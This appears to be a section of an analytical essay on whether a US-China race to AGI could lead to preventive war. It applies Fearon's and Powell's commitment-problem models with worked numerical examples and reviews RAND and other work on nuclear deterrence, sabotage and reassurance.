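If only one side gains AGI, the other becomes the declining state, and its decline could be very fast. Suppose the rising power starts at 70 per cent of the ruling power's size. Ten extra points of growth for the rising power alone would let it overtake in about three years, while the same gain for the ruling power alone would reduce the rising power to about 50 per cent of the ruling power's size in five years. If China had AGI first, the United States would be the side losing its lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American restrictions on China partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That belief could create a motive for preventive action even if it were false.

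Neither country may be able to keep AGI to itself for long. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dispute over whether rivals will copy breakthroughs quickly or find catching up increasingly slow and expensive. The small gap between the two countries' public models supports the view that copying will be quick. But a country that copied an AGI system would still need chips to run it, and at present the United States could run many more copies than China.

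Even a country that developed AGI first would still have to put it to use, which Ding compares to a marathon after a sprint. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that a later adopter could pull ahead if it managed AI accidents better.

The two governments may disagree about which of these cases applies. American officials who look at electricity and factories could conclude that time favours China, while Chinese officials who look at chips could conclude that it favours the United States. Each government might then believe that its own country is the declining one.

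## When an expected shift would make an attack look worthwhile

Believing that their country is declining doesn't by itself give leaders a reason to attack. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some division of the disputed benefits that leaves both countries better off than a war would. A theory of preventive attack has to explain why the two countries can't agree on such a division.

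### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Even if two states know each other's strength and motives perfectly, the commitment problem can lead to war, because no higher authority can hold the rising state to a promise to keep its demands modest. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack.

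Fearon's example is 1914. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, and Austrian leaders thought this would threaten their empire's stability. Russia might have offered to hold back, but nobody would have believed it.

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a shift has to be. Let everything in dispute be worth 1, of which 0.1 falls today and 0.9 after the balance of power has shifted. The declining state wins a war today with probability p1 and a later war with probability p2. War costs it c, and giving in later is worth s. The most the rising state can offer today is all of today's benefits, or 0.1. Later it will offer no more than it must, so the declining state can expect only the better of fighting and giving in. The declining state therefore attacks if

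p1 − c > 0.1 + 0.9 × max(s, p2 − c)

| Case | p1 | p2 | c | s | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decline, cheap war | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| Larger decline, cheap war | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Total decline, costly war | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total decline, ruinous war, giving in means destruction | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

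When the losses from war would be small, a declining state does better by attacking if it expects its chance of winning to fall by ten percentage points, but not if it expects a fall of five. When the losses would be 0.5 or more, no expected decline makes an attack worthwhile, because attacking is then worth at most 0.1 and the state can get that much by waiting and giving in.

The last row is the exception. Leaders who equate giving in with destruction may attack even though the losses from war would equal the value of everything in dispute. But they must also expect little chance of winning a later war. If they expected an even chance, waiting would be worth −0.35 and they would hold off.

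The timing of the shift matters as much as its size. In the cases where war brings small losses, if 0.3 of the benefits came before the shift instead of 0.1, the chance of winning would have to drop below about 39 per cent for an attack to be worthwhile. If half of the benefits came before the shift, no drop would be large enough.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism can produce preventive wars, preemptive attacks and wars over territory that gives its owner a military advantage. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one round than the two states would save by not fighting. For states that care almost as much about the future as the present, his condition for preventive war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits,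 the chance of winning has to shift by more than 11 percentage points, and if it destroys a quarter, by more than 33. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. Powell's thresholds are higher than those in the simplified example because his declining state makes the offers and so keeps all the benefits that war would have destroyed.

Economic growth, even with a large boost from AI, falls well short of these thresholds. Suppose, crudely, that a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two economies' combined output, and that the two governments can renegotiate every year. The rising power in the earlier example, whose economy is 70 per cent as large as its rival's, would improve its chance by about 0.6 percentage points in a year. If AI added ten percentage points to the rising power's growth and none to its rival's, the improvement would be about 2.8 points. On these assumptions,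 a preventive attack would make sense only if AI caused a more abrupt shift than an economic boom could, such as through a military breakthrough.

### Who would attack over AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, ask whether AGI could create a shift of this kind. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, quotes the four variables in their framework:

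- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

These variables correspond roughly to the terms of the model. The expected shift is the gap between p1 and p2, the effectiveness of an attack is part of p1, and its cost is c. The fourth variable affects s, because giving in is worth little to leaders who expect their rival to keep demanding more.

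The first variable depends partly on how quickly AGI spreads through economies and armed forces. If it spread slowly, a country that was behind would have time to catch up and less reason to use force. The pressure to attack would be much greater if AI systems could improve themselves and change the military balance within months.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is surprising because in most discussions of an AI race, the losing state is the one expected to attack.

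The simplified model suggests one reason they could be right. Suppose war costs 0.3. A country that is already behind and has a 40 per cent chance of winning gets 0.1 from attacking. It can do at least as well by waiting, so it stays at peace however bad its prospects. A country with a monopoly on AGI and a 90 per cent chance of winning gets 0.6 from attacking, and would do better to attack than to let its chance fall to 85 per cent. On this reasoning, the dangerous period comes after one country reaches AGI, when its rival is about to catch up, and the country more likely to attack is the one that reached AGI first.

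This finding rests on reasoning about scenarios, since no country has ever had such a monopoly. Other writers who start from similar theory are more worried. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for example, applies Fearon's 1995 article to AI and finds a significant risk. Much of the disagreement is about how decisive AGI would be against a country with nuclear weapons.

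### Nuclear weapons and the cost of war

Fearon has since taken up that question in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He argues that AGI is unlikely to remove second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. To remove it, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against those that survived.

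A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and no backup, it would work only 37 per cent of the time. The defender could make the strike harder with decoys and random movements. Even better intelligence couldn't predict random movements that hadn't been chosen yet.

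Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. A country facing a much better missile shield could build more missiles, use ones that change course in flight, or find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Turning a brilliant design into a working defence would also take factories, training and many decisions, which would give the other side time to respond.

If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth gives a country little power to conquer a nuclear-armed one. His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country that size would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon compares great-power conflict then to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a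 higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid the stronger one.

Nuclear weapons therefore weaken the case for a preventive attack. They make attacking now more dangerous, and they make decline less frightening, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities doesn't have to accept every demand. The second effect matters for the last row of the table, where leaders attack because they expect to be helpless later.

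But this protects homelands much better than it protects Taiwan. Fearon accepts that AI-guided targeting could help a country seize territory that its opponent considers less than vital, and mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also expects countries to build more weapons and adopt riskier postures if AI makes their arsenals look vulnerable. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike, which would make any resulting war preemptive rather than preventive.

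Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon responds to this kind of argument that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy would protect against it and racing to build it would make no sense. That is a good reason not to base policy on the assumption that AGI's powers would be unlimited, but it doesn't show what AGI could or couldn't do.

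### Acting on a false belief

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same collection that the actual pace of progress toward AGI matters less for stability than leaders' beliefs and expectations about it. A government decides whether to attack based on what it thinks AGI will do, so it could attack to prevent a military advantage that its rival was never going to have.

Mueller compares Chinese leaders who might face a decisive loss in the AGI race to Japan's leaders in 1941, whose desperation led them into a disastrous war. A government weighs war against the future it expects without one, so even a terrible war can look like the better option. But Mueller also describes a scenario in which China lets the United States reach AGI first, learns from American research and then puts the technology to better use. A Chinese government that expected to do this would have little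 reason to attack.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs about AGI change what people are willing to do. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI, and those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action. The exercises show what advisers might recommend, but a president might decide differently with nuclear war at stake.

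China's leaders would attack out of fear only if they expected something close to the collapse of their state. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines whether they would expect the Communist Party to fall, or China to stop being a great power, if the United States alone had superintelligence. It points out that a US lead of a week in reaching some threshold wouldn't be enough, because the gap in capabilities matters, and China would have much less to fear if it stayed nearly level.

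Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons to doubt that either government would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless, though they note that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The first reason seems the weakest, because leaders' disbelief will fade as AI systems improve.

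AI is also hard to count, unlike missiles or ships, so each government could overestimate its chances of winning. If both think they would probably win, they may find no bargain that satisfies them both, even without a commitment problem. This resembles Rovner's explanation of the Peloponnesian War, in which each side expected a quick victory.

Small attacks may tempt leaders more than large ones. Mueller counts cyberattacks and other sabotage as preventive attacks, and notes that if an attack has almost no downside for the attacker, a government may try it even with a poor chance of success. The victim may not know whom to blame, which weakens the threat of retaliation. The low probability of a deliberate war is only partly reassuring, because a government that intends only sabotage could end up in a war.

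### Threats or reassurance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. If every government expected this, none would try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

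In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the comparison with the Cold War is wrong because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas this scheme depends on both sides being ready to do so. He doubts that either country could stop the other's AI development without using nuclear weapons, or could tell when to act. Each government would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistake could start a war.

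Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their own systems and societies harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one country control over the other. He also notes that, by most accounts, Chinese officials don't see such a moment approaching. His strategy would be under much more strain if they came to expect one.

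A promise of restraint faces the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that a government that planned to exploit its advantage would make the same promise as one that didn't, then break it once it was strong enough. Even a sincere government could change its mind or lose office. But Patell and Guest think reassurance could still help, because China might doubt that AI will give the United States a decisive advantage, or that the United States would use one to threaten China's survival. In that case, the promise only has to lower China's fear enough to make war the worse choice.

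Resilience doesn't depend on trust in the same way. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. These measures would make an attack less likely to succeed, but they would do less to calm a rival that feared American power, because they would also protect the American lead.

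Root (2026) uses game theory to model the same choice in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version, both countries would be better off cooperating than sabotaging each other, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when both countries also face growing shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, but only if both governments take those dangers seriously.

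### Talk of inevitable war

Xi Jinping, who had raised the Thucydides trap with Trump in May and September 2026, used the phrase again in November. Trump has described AI as a contest with a single winner. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will stay ahead of China. A Chinese government that took these statements literally would have more reason to fear losing the race.

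The Chinese commentator Gao Zhikai has warned that believing war is inevitable encourages countries to fight it sooner. The model supports this. In the third row of the table, the declining state would have no chance of winning later, but war is so destructive that it still prefers to wait, because it can give in instead of fighting. Leaders who think war will come whatever they concede don't think they have that option. For them, waiting is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or −0.44, so attacking now, which is worth 0, looks better.
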